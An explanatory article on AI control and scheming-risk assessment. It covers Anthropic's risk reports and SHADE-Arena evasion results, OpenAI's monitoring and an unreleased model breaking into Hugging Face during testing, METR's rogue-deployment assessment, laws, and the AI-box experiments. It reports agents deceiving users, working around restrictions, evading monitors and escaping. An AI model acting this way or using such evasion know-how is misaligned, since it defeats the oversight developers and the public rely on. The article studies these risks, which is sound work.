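Google DeepMind published an argument that its models could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm, but outside reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide anything. Anthropic has published a series of such arguments about its own models since October 2025, and its safety policy now requires it to keep doing so. All of them rely partly on monitoring, but for a long time Anthropic offered little evidence about whether the monitoring would withstand a model trying to get past it.

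### What the policy asks for

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company added a threshold for AI research ability in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, once it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher level once it could dramatically accelerate progress in AI. Anthropic's main concern at AI R&D-4 was that a model might sabotage the company from within.

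If a model crossed that line, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case. Bowman and colleagues quote the policy as requiring the case to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would cover the model's capabilities, its alignment, and "mitigations (such as monitoring and other safeguards)". This committed Anthropic to describing its safeguards, which it could do without ever testing them against attacks. Google DeepMind was more specific in its February 2025 framework, where it named control evaluations and said what failing one would mean.

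In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the company's commitment to bring its models' risks down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic reasoned that the world might end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

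Anthropic's recommendations now include a "strong argument" that AI systems won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects this argument to be fairly simple at first and to rely heavily on what models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, a developer will probably need some combination of restrictions and code review, capability tests, evidence about the model's propensities, and "Monitoring and/or restricting AI behavior and usage internally". In 2024, Clymer and colleagues predicted much the same shift from arguments based on inability to arguments based on control.

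Anthropic's own duty is lighter. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that describes its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. The report must discuss how effective the safeguards are, but the policy doesn't specify what evidence to include. Anthropic plans adversarial tests of its alignment audits and its safeguards against misuse by users. It makes no similar promise about the monitors that watch its own agents, and version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, does not mention control evaluations.

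### A practice run

Anthropic tried out the affirmative case in a pilot report, released on 28 October 2025, before it had to write one. In it, Bowman and colleagues assessed sabotage risk, meaning the risk that misaligned actions by a model would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They focused on Claude Opus 4 as Anthropic used it in summer 2025 and said much less about newer models. They judged the risk to be "very low, but not completely negligible". They called the document a "risk report" because they weren't claiming to have met a risk limit set in advance. Unlike the pilot, the control safety case sketched in January 2025 started from a 1% limit, so a bad enough test result would have made it fail.

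The team examined nine routes to catastrophe, including sabotaged safety research, poisoned training data and a model stealing its own weights. Three general claims supported the conclusion, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
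- On complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

Two of these are inability claims and the last is about alignment. Bowman and colleagues found them reassuring but insufficient, so they also examined the obstacles on each route, including safeguards. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) describes informal monitoring by employees in the course of their work, automated checks on past coding sessions, monitoring of proposed code changes and ordinary security monitoring.

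### Why the three arguments didn't fit

The team originally planned to make three largely independent arguments, from inability, alignment and control (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*).

The inability argument was already "pretty dubious" for simple forms of sabotage, because models could do a fair amount of harm if nobody monitored them or tried to stop them. The alignment argument almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out that something unusual would throw a model out of its normal character just when it could do damage. Bowman thought people knew what a good control argument would look like, but that no leading developer had all the infrastructure to make one compelling. Privacy and response time still forced awkward compromises.

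The three arguments were also hard to separate, because the inability argument depended partly on monitoring, as it did in Google DeepMind's scheming case. Bowman's team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them separately for each route. The work took about six months, most of which went on finding out who would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and whether anyone would get an urgent alert. This meant talking to hundreds of people. The team also discovered that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the nine routes.

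A company needs this knowledge before it can run a sensible control evaluation. Bowman learned much more from real deployments than from the hypothetical ones in Anthropic's earlier exercises. But asking staff what a monitor should catch doesn't show what it would catch if a model tried to evade it.

To review the pilot, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of an internal critique, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed one employee. It agreed that the risk was very low. Its main concern was that Opus 4 might have learned to keep simple misaligned aims out of its written reasoning, especially if training had put pressure on that reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure was negligible, but after investigating further it found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report. METR therefore thought the pilot might overstate how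 reliable monitoring was.

METR also asked how Anthropic had checked its monitors' accuracy, and the company shared some evidence privately. METR considered testing the monitors itself on a collection of recorded AI misbehaviour but, after consulting Anthropic's researchers, decided that the examples were too unlike what the monitors were meant to detect. It recommended that Anthropic test the monitors on models deliberately made misaligned, or on incidents that people had already identified. The pilot's conclusion therefore relied on the existence of monitoring and on the model's clumsiness, and no control evaluation supported it.

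### Claude Opus 4.6

In late 2025 Anthropic promised a similar report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It preferred this to relying on "difficult and subjective" assessments of whether a model had reached AI R&D-4. The assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the end, none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but five had originally said this was likely or already possible and changed their answers when the company followed up. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* raises the possibility that the follow-up pressured them.

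Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 again called the risk very low but not negligible. Three of its four main claims were about whether the model had dangerous goals. Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce them, that its tests had found no sign of them, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.

The fourth claim combined inability with control. Opus 4.6 had limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to carry out complex long-term plans, so Anthropic thought it would struggle to do anything ambitious and harmful with the company's safeguards in place. The safeguards were meant to manage the risk left over from the alignment argument, chiefly that the model would misbehave in a rare, untested situation. Catching an occasional lapse is much easier than stopping a model that consistently plans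 to defeat its monitors, so even a sound argument of this kind would be weaker than a control argument.

The closest thing to a control evaluation in these four claims was SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its ordinary work. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing that a monitor could read, and 16% of the time without written reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with similar skill and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught".

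That is reasonable if the model would have to succeed repeatedly. If every failure exposed it, an 18% success rate per attempt would give it about a 0.02% chance of succeeding five times in a row. But an 18% chance of success would be alarming for a single irreversible act.

Anthropic acknowledged that the test's evidence wasn't strong, that it had no human performance to compare with the model's, and that it had only instructed the model to attack, not retrained it to do so. It also noted that the monitor saw all of the model's reasoning and actions, which monitors in real deployments did not always see. In another test, Anthropic checked whether the model could misbehave so rarely that evaluators would never notice, but the model plainly wasn't performing at its best, and the company had no confidence in the results. Anthropic later told METR that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological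 problems and that the true success rate was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that the other experiments contained undiscovered mistakes.

Anthropic had stress-tested its alignment audits more thoroughly. In one exercise, researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models. The exercise resembles a control evaluation, but it tested whether an audit could find a bad model before it could act, rather than what would happen if the audit missed it. The researchers also hadn't explicitly trained the three models to conceal their sabotage.

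METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report and again agreed with the conclusion. But it was uncertain whether the model was unable to hide its goals, because the model might recognise artificial test scenarios. METR's own preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring even with its written reasoning turned off. METR added that whatever made an agent misbehave might also affect the AI monitors watching it.

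METR recommended red-teaming both the review of proposed code changes and the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It also recommended raising the coverage of the Claude Code monitoring from 10% to nearly 100%. At 10% coverage, even a monitor that caught every lapse in the activity it covered would miss about nine lapses in ten overall, leaving them to other safeguards. So this report, like the pilot, relied on monitoring that Anthropic had not yet shown could resist attack.

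Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but the process changed the report. METR reviewed two versions, and the revisions between them led it to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. One reason for METR's confidence was that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is fair evidence about the risk, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model. Anthropic also planned to publish the report shortly after the launch, so it is hard to know whether anything in the report could have prevented the release.

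### Tests of the monitoring

Two months later, Anthropic reported some red-teaming of its monitoring in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The first version, dated 7 April, placed this work under the monitoring of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The work therefore tested oversight of training, whereas most control research is about what agents do once deployed. Three days later, the company corrected the document to clarify that the red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. METR also red-teamed Anthropic's internal monitoring and found weaknesses, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's assessment of several companies.

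Anthropic had meanwhile begun publishing regular risk reports under the new policy. The first was its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, whose section on sabotage opened with the same claims about training and alignment tests as the Opus 4.6 report. The next came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In that second report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

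Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives safeguards a more explicit role in its argument. Anthropic claims that safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophe from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in particular situations, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from severe misalignment that is pervasive and undetected.

Redwood Research designed control evaluations to address pervasive, undetected misalignment. If control were the only protection, safeguards that were only "somewhat likely" to stop a misaligned model would be a poor basis for deployment. Anthropic can accept them because it also considers such misalignment very unlikely. As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has this kind of misalignment and will attempt a catastrophe, and a 60% chance that the safeguards would stop it. The overall risk is then 0.8%. Better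 control could still reduce that risk substantially, since safeguards that worked 95% of the time would bring it down to 0.1%.

By August Anthropic could also point to evaluations of its automated monitoring, and the report has a section on them. This monitoring checks agents' work after the event, so it can't stop an irreversible act. The company therefore also uses measures that block actions, such as code review and isolated workspaces. None of the report's main claims includes a failure rate for the safeguards. Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

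Anthropic's monitoring also remained incomplete. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, Anthropic disclosed an incident with unmonitored agents, and its after-the-event monitoring still didn't cover all employees. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

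Anthropic also describes telling unreleased models to try to escape from the isolated environments in which it runs tests, so that it can find and repair weaknesses. This is a small control evaluation, with an instructed attacker and a real safeguard. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and during the pause it built a new monitor for that work. In this case a safeguard does seem to have affected what the company was willing to do, though it was waiting for a working monitor, which is a lower bar than a monitor that has survived a determined attack.

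METR's staff had less information when they reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers can find gaps in an argument by reading a document, but to judge whether a monitor would withstand attacks, they need access to the monitor or to the results of attacks on it.

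### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

METR had much better access for a separate investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had changed the relevant threshold twice since February 2026, when the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

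The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

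METR published its findings on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The main result, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), was that development was moving at around twice the pace of a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping other developers move faster.

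Anthropic had said in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued on 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the company already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

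Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop developing or deploying models, or to run a control evaluation. The firmest new requirement is outside review. The policy calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the AI research threshold. When a Risk Report covers such a model and the report's redactions would keep readers from judging its conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic could argue that no current model qualifies, since it based its statement on models it doesn't have yet.

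For this stage, the policy also sets out Anthropic's plans to pursue ambitious security research and reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The policy goes further in recommending that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, using monitoring and restrictions more than before. It also recommends that they allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. That possibility is no longer remote, because the August report already included Claude's review of the risk assessment.

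Anthropic has promised to delay its work until it can make such an argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make the argument, it has promised to match their safety measures, delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, though Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

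Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If it triggers an outside review, the reviewer will have to say whether the report, including any evidence Anthropic offers that its safeguards work, contains enough information to assess the risks.

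## What do other developers, outside assessors and laws add?

Critics once complained that AI companies' safety plans barely addressed scheming. They made a partial exception for Anthropic, whose early thoughts on its most capable models called for red-teaming to confirm that a model couldn't do harm quickly enough to evade detection. One critic responded that a company would also need thorough control evaluations.

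The simplest form of the complaint is out of date, because the leading developers now write at length about models that might work against them. The complaint still partly applies to the evidence these developers require of themselves.

### What OpenAI counts as evidence

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

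The company distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model. For the second group it lists five claims that it might defend:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself.
- The model applies human values even in unfamiliar settings.
- The model follows its instructions, and these rule out the harm.
- People and AI monitors detect harmful actions and prevent them.
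- The model lacks the access it would need to do the harm.

The first is an inability argument, the next two are alignment arguments and the last two are control arguments.

For the claim about monitoring, OpenAI suggests that red-teamers could train "an arbitrarily adversarial agent", or pretend to be an agent themselves, and check that the monitors catch a high proportion of the harmful behaviour. This is a control evaluation, though OpenAI doesn't call it one, in which an attack policy replaces the model's own. OpenAI also suggests studying whether the people who receive a monitor's warnings understand them and act before significant harm occurs. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had no such check on how people respond to warnings.

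One suggested test of the claim about access is a "canary evaluation", in which the model tries to get past a simpler, weaker version of the company's security controls. If it can't, it presumably can't get past the real ones either. This inference is sensible but fails if the model is sandbagging.

OpenAI presents these tests as illustrations and doesn't commit to any of them. It needs to establish only "one or more" of the five claims for each route to harm, so it could rest its whole argument on the model's good behaviour. It also doesn't say how much a monitor may miss. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, welcomes the attention to misalignment in internal deployment. But it objects that OpenAI says almost nothing about the level of assurance it wants, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That objection seems right, because a monitor that catches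 80% of attacks and one that catches 99.9% could both pass, depending on who was judging.

The critique also points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI requires these safeguards before large-scale internal deployment of a model that reaches the High level for cybersecurity. It requires only security controls for a model that reaches High for self-improvement, which means the model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model would be well placed to sabotage research. OpenAI does suggest a wider rule, under which models that can act alone over long periods would need a report on misalignment safeguards once they reached High in any category, but it lists this as a "potential response" in an area still under study.

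A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can do so without the group, though the board may reverse it. A failed red-team test would therefore count against a deployment without necessarily stopping it. Version 2 still cites the test without relying on it, though it describes the test more exactly than most promises do.

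### Tens of millions of coding sessions

In March 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen's survey of published work, drafted with Claude's help, summarises the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's reasoning and everything it did with its tools. The system missed less than 0.1% of the coding traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups.

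Over five months the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. None triggered the most severe alert, which OpenAI reserved for coherent scheming. About 1,000 sessions, at most roughly one in 10,000, triggered a moderate alert, and many of these came from staff deliberately testing the system. Agents did sometimes deceive users or work around restrictions, but each behavior occurred in less than 1% of traffic. OpenAI found that agents were too eager to finish their assigned tasks, but saw no sign that they had aims of their own.

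The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported independently. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it "can't confidently quantify false-negative rates" on real traffic without dedicated control evaluations and red-teaming.

OpenAI had tried once to test the monitor against deliberate evasion. It had an agent attempt to slip sabotage into proposed changes to the company's code. The latest monitor caught every attempt, but OpenAI called the task "unrealistically easy for the monitor in many ways". miclchen reports that OpenAI's plans included control evaluations to measure how many purpose-built attacks the monitor caught, and whether a monitor might cooperate with the agent it was watching. The possibility of cooperation was a pressing concern because the monitor and many of the agents came from the same family of models.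 OpenAI responded that it checked every session several times with different monitors, some of them older models, but agreed that it needed to measure the danger better.

In March, then, OpenAI had carried out one easy control evaluation and promised harder ones.

### The model nobody was watching

That summer, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Monitoring wasn't running on the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

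OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) explains the gap. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had left out some other training and test runs in which models used tools. The 99.9% coverage figure applied to the coding agents. Even the most demanding control evaluation of the coding monitor would not have found this weakness, because the monitor was never attached to the model that escaped. The framework's rule for High capability might not have helped either, since it requires safeguards against misalignment only before large-scale internal deployment, and this model was still being tested.

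OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and red-teamed its research environments. It also built a new monitoring system, in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A model could therefore have about an hour before anyone stopped it, which is long enough for some kinds of harm. The company relies on isolation from the internet and other security measures to limit what the model can do in that time.

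The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools on any model at least as capable as its Sol model. A developer that devotes this much computing power to monitoring has a strong commercial reason to find out whether it works. The developer also has a reason to want a version that uses less, which somebody would have to test again.

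In August OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment on a smaller scale. This came close to relying on evidence about safeguards, because a valuable run depended on that evidence. But OpenAI didn't say what result would let the run begin, and its decision depended partly on whether the models seemed well behaved.

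On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. In this situation, version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework leaves that standard to OpenAI, which had begun writing stronger requirements weeks before its conclusion about Astra.

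Later that month OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The sketches of 2024 and 2025 were mostly about deploying a finished model, but after a model had escaped during a test, it made sense to require the argument before training continued.

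OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. It also shows that by the end of October OpenAI was testing its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Recorded incidents show whether a monitor would catch something that has already happened. Simulated attacks and red-teaming address the question that the March figures left open, so within seven months OpenAI had begun collecting the evidence it had said was missing.

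### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon in 2025

Four other large developers published safety frameworks in 2025, and none of them made a control evaluation a condition of deployment. These frameworks came out before California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026, so the companies' current policies may differ.

| Company | Version | Closest risk to a model acting against its developer | How the company would assess it |
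|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | February 2025 | None; the framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Not applicable |
| xAI | August 2025 | Loss of control | A benchmark of how often the model lies under pressure |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Advanced autonomy | Capability tests |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Automated AI research | Capability tests |

xAI was the only one of the four to name loss of control as a category, and its test measured what a model chooses to do. It was prepared to deploy a model that lied in fewer than half of the benchmark's cases. A scheming model could pass by answering honestly, and the result would say nothing about whether xAI's safeguards could contain it. Microsoft and Amazon set thresholds for abilities that would make a misaligned model more dangerous, which is the starting point for an inability argument. For these four companies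 the early complaint about scheming was still largely fair in 2025.

### METR inside four companies

Meta still took part in an outside assessment of this risk a year after its framework. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them.

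METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). These categories correspond closely to inability, alignment and control in a developer's safety case, except that METR was looking for reasons to worry rather than for reassurance.

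METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. The reassuring part of this conclusion depends on the models' limited abilities. If safeguards had been enough by themselves, METR could have said that the agents had no opportunity. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months as models improved.

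METR tested the models itself but relied heavily on what the four companies told it about their monitoring, so the assessment was not a control evaluation of all four. For Anthropic, METR could also draw on a separate exercise in which it attacked the company's internal monitoring, and it said it would like to do something similar elsewhere.

The arrangement improved on METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports because no participant could veto publication. METR also acknowledged the arrangement's limits. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it had approved the use of its private information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started and left. Participants could redact private details, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible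 nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. One reader commented that METR needed those relationships more than the companies needed the assessment.

METR assessed whole companies over a fixed period instead of single models before release. This suits a risk that comes from internal use, but it means the report couldn't be the basis for any particular deployment decision. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

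### Duties to assess

METR's pilot was voluntary, but the law now requires the largest developers to address some of the same questions, whether or not they invite outside assessors.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that decline to sign it, as Meta did that month, must show compliance by other means. Signatories must assess loss of control as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and the Californian law. The framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when the model evades its developer's controls.

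The Code also requires safety measures to be robust under adversarial pressure. Its examples are of people attacking models, by jailbreaking them or retraining them to remove their safeguards. A signatory could reasonably read the requirement as covering a model's own attacks on its monitor, but the Code doesn't specify a test for them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) addresses internal use more directly. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must regularly send a summary of these assessments to the state's emergency services office. It must also report certain incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic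 risk.

That last duty does not apply when the deception happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Without this exception, a company running a control evaluation might have had to report to the state that its red team had got a model to beat the monitor, and would have had a good reason not to run the evaluation.

Neither law requires a control evaluation. A developer that must assess the risk that a model will circumvent oversight can do so with tests showing that the model is too weak to, or with evidence that it shows no inclination to. A duty to run a control evaluation would require the developer to attack its own safeguards on the assumption that the model was hostile, and to report how often the attacks worked. A developer could comply with SB 53 whether it had spent three months attacking its monitor or had only described it.

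The laws may still lead companies towards such tests indirectly. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, with three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier when it can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. It reaches the third when monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. The third tier closely resembles the threshold that Google DeepMind introduced in February 2025 and later dropped, in that both depend on the monitor as well as the model. To assign a capable model to a tier, OpenAI would probably have to test the monitor against attempts to evade it. For now, OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

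The legal definitions also cover smaller disasters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The document OpenAI wrote for regulators sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A safeguard that meets the first standard might not meet the second, since many more failures would count.

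California's SB 53 also obliges a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a company promised in its framework not to deploy any agent whose monitor missed more than 1% of a red team's attacks, the state could penalise it for doing so. The threat of a penalty would make the promise much more valuable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the document that satisfies the law. OpenAI's suggestion that red-teamers train a hostile agent to test the monitors is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, as one of the illustrative examples.

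## How does its reception compare with that of AI boxing?

The worry that an AI might try to get around its overseers now shapes company policies and laws. Twenty years ago, it mostly led to arguments about AI boxing, the idea of keeping a powerful AI safe by confining it and limiting its contact with the world. Several of the best-known writers on boxing recommended it as one precaution among others, though many people remember it as an idea that researchers considered and rejected.

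AI boxing comes partly from computer security. Roman Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* traces it to Butler Lampson, who asked in 1973 how to run a program so that it could pass information only to whoever had called it. Later writers applied the question to machines more intelligent than the people confining them. Yampolskiy's 2012 survey of the field, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, credits Eric Drexler with suggesting that people could confine such machines and still study and use what they produced. Vernor Vinge objected that the machine would get out. He compared it to a person locked at home by masters who thought a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for them. He argued that the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to freedom.

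### The AI-box experiments

The usual objection to boxing was that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would persuade the people guarding it to let it out. People who heard this often replied that they could just say no. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on how to build AI with benevolent aims, offered to test that reply with a game.

Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer, and the other player was a gatekeeper with sole authority to let it out. They talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand never to give in, and won a small payment for holding out. Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money or make real threats. He also couldn't win by a trick, under rules he wrote down after the second game but says he had already been following. The gatekeeper had to decide to set the AI free, so talking the gatekeeper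 into accepting the blueprint of a dangerous machine didn't count.

Nathan Russell played in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean played that July with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out. Other people then offered stakes of thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky writes in his essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* that he played three more games, won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like what losing did to him.

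Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won. The rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome, so that sceptics can't read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. His only hint was that he had used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is about right. Even with a random sample of gatekeepers, three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 15% to 95%. The sample wasn't random, because Yudkowsky at first played only against people who favoured boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later said he had tried to ignore the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Another participant in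 that discussion thought a bet made the game less realistic, since it gives gatekeepers a reason to refuse even when they have come to believe releasing the AI would be right.

The games refute the claim that nobody who had firmly decided to say no could be persuaded. Yampolskiy concluded more broadly in his survey that human-level intelligence is enough to escape from a box. But the box in these games was a single person who had to keep listening and couldn't consult anyone real. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or a third party who would read the chat to judge whether the AI had tricked its way out, but left them for others to try. Forum members kept playing. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported winning two more games and drew up changes to Yudkowsky's rules, which Tuxedage had found inadequate.

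The game anticipated control evaluations by having a person supply the hostile behaviour, as a red team does, so the test didn't need a hostile AI. But the secrecy made it useless for engineering, because someone who wanted to build a better box in 2002 couldn't find out what had gone wrong with the last one. After a control evaluation, the blue team can study a successful attack and repair the safeguards.

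### What the academic authors recommended

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered how people might keep an intelligence explosion "leakproof". In an intelligence explosion, or singularity, each generation of AI rapidly creates a more capable one. Chalmers proposed building the early systems inside simulated worlds, where people could watch them before giving them access to the real world. He accepted that a perfect seal was "impossible, or at least pointless", because observing the AI lets some information out. People would also have to stop information about themselves from getting in, since a superintelligence could use it to work out how to persuade them. Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. But he thought containment was more likely to work on earlier systems, and he still recommended simulated worlds as safer than giving an AI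 a physical body.

If the early systems turned out to be benign, people could gradually relax the barriers. A scheming AI could defeat this part of the plan by behaving well until somebody let it out.

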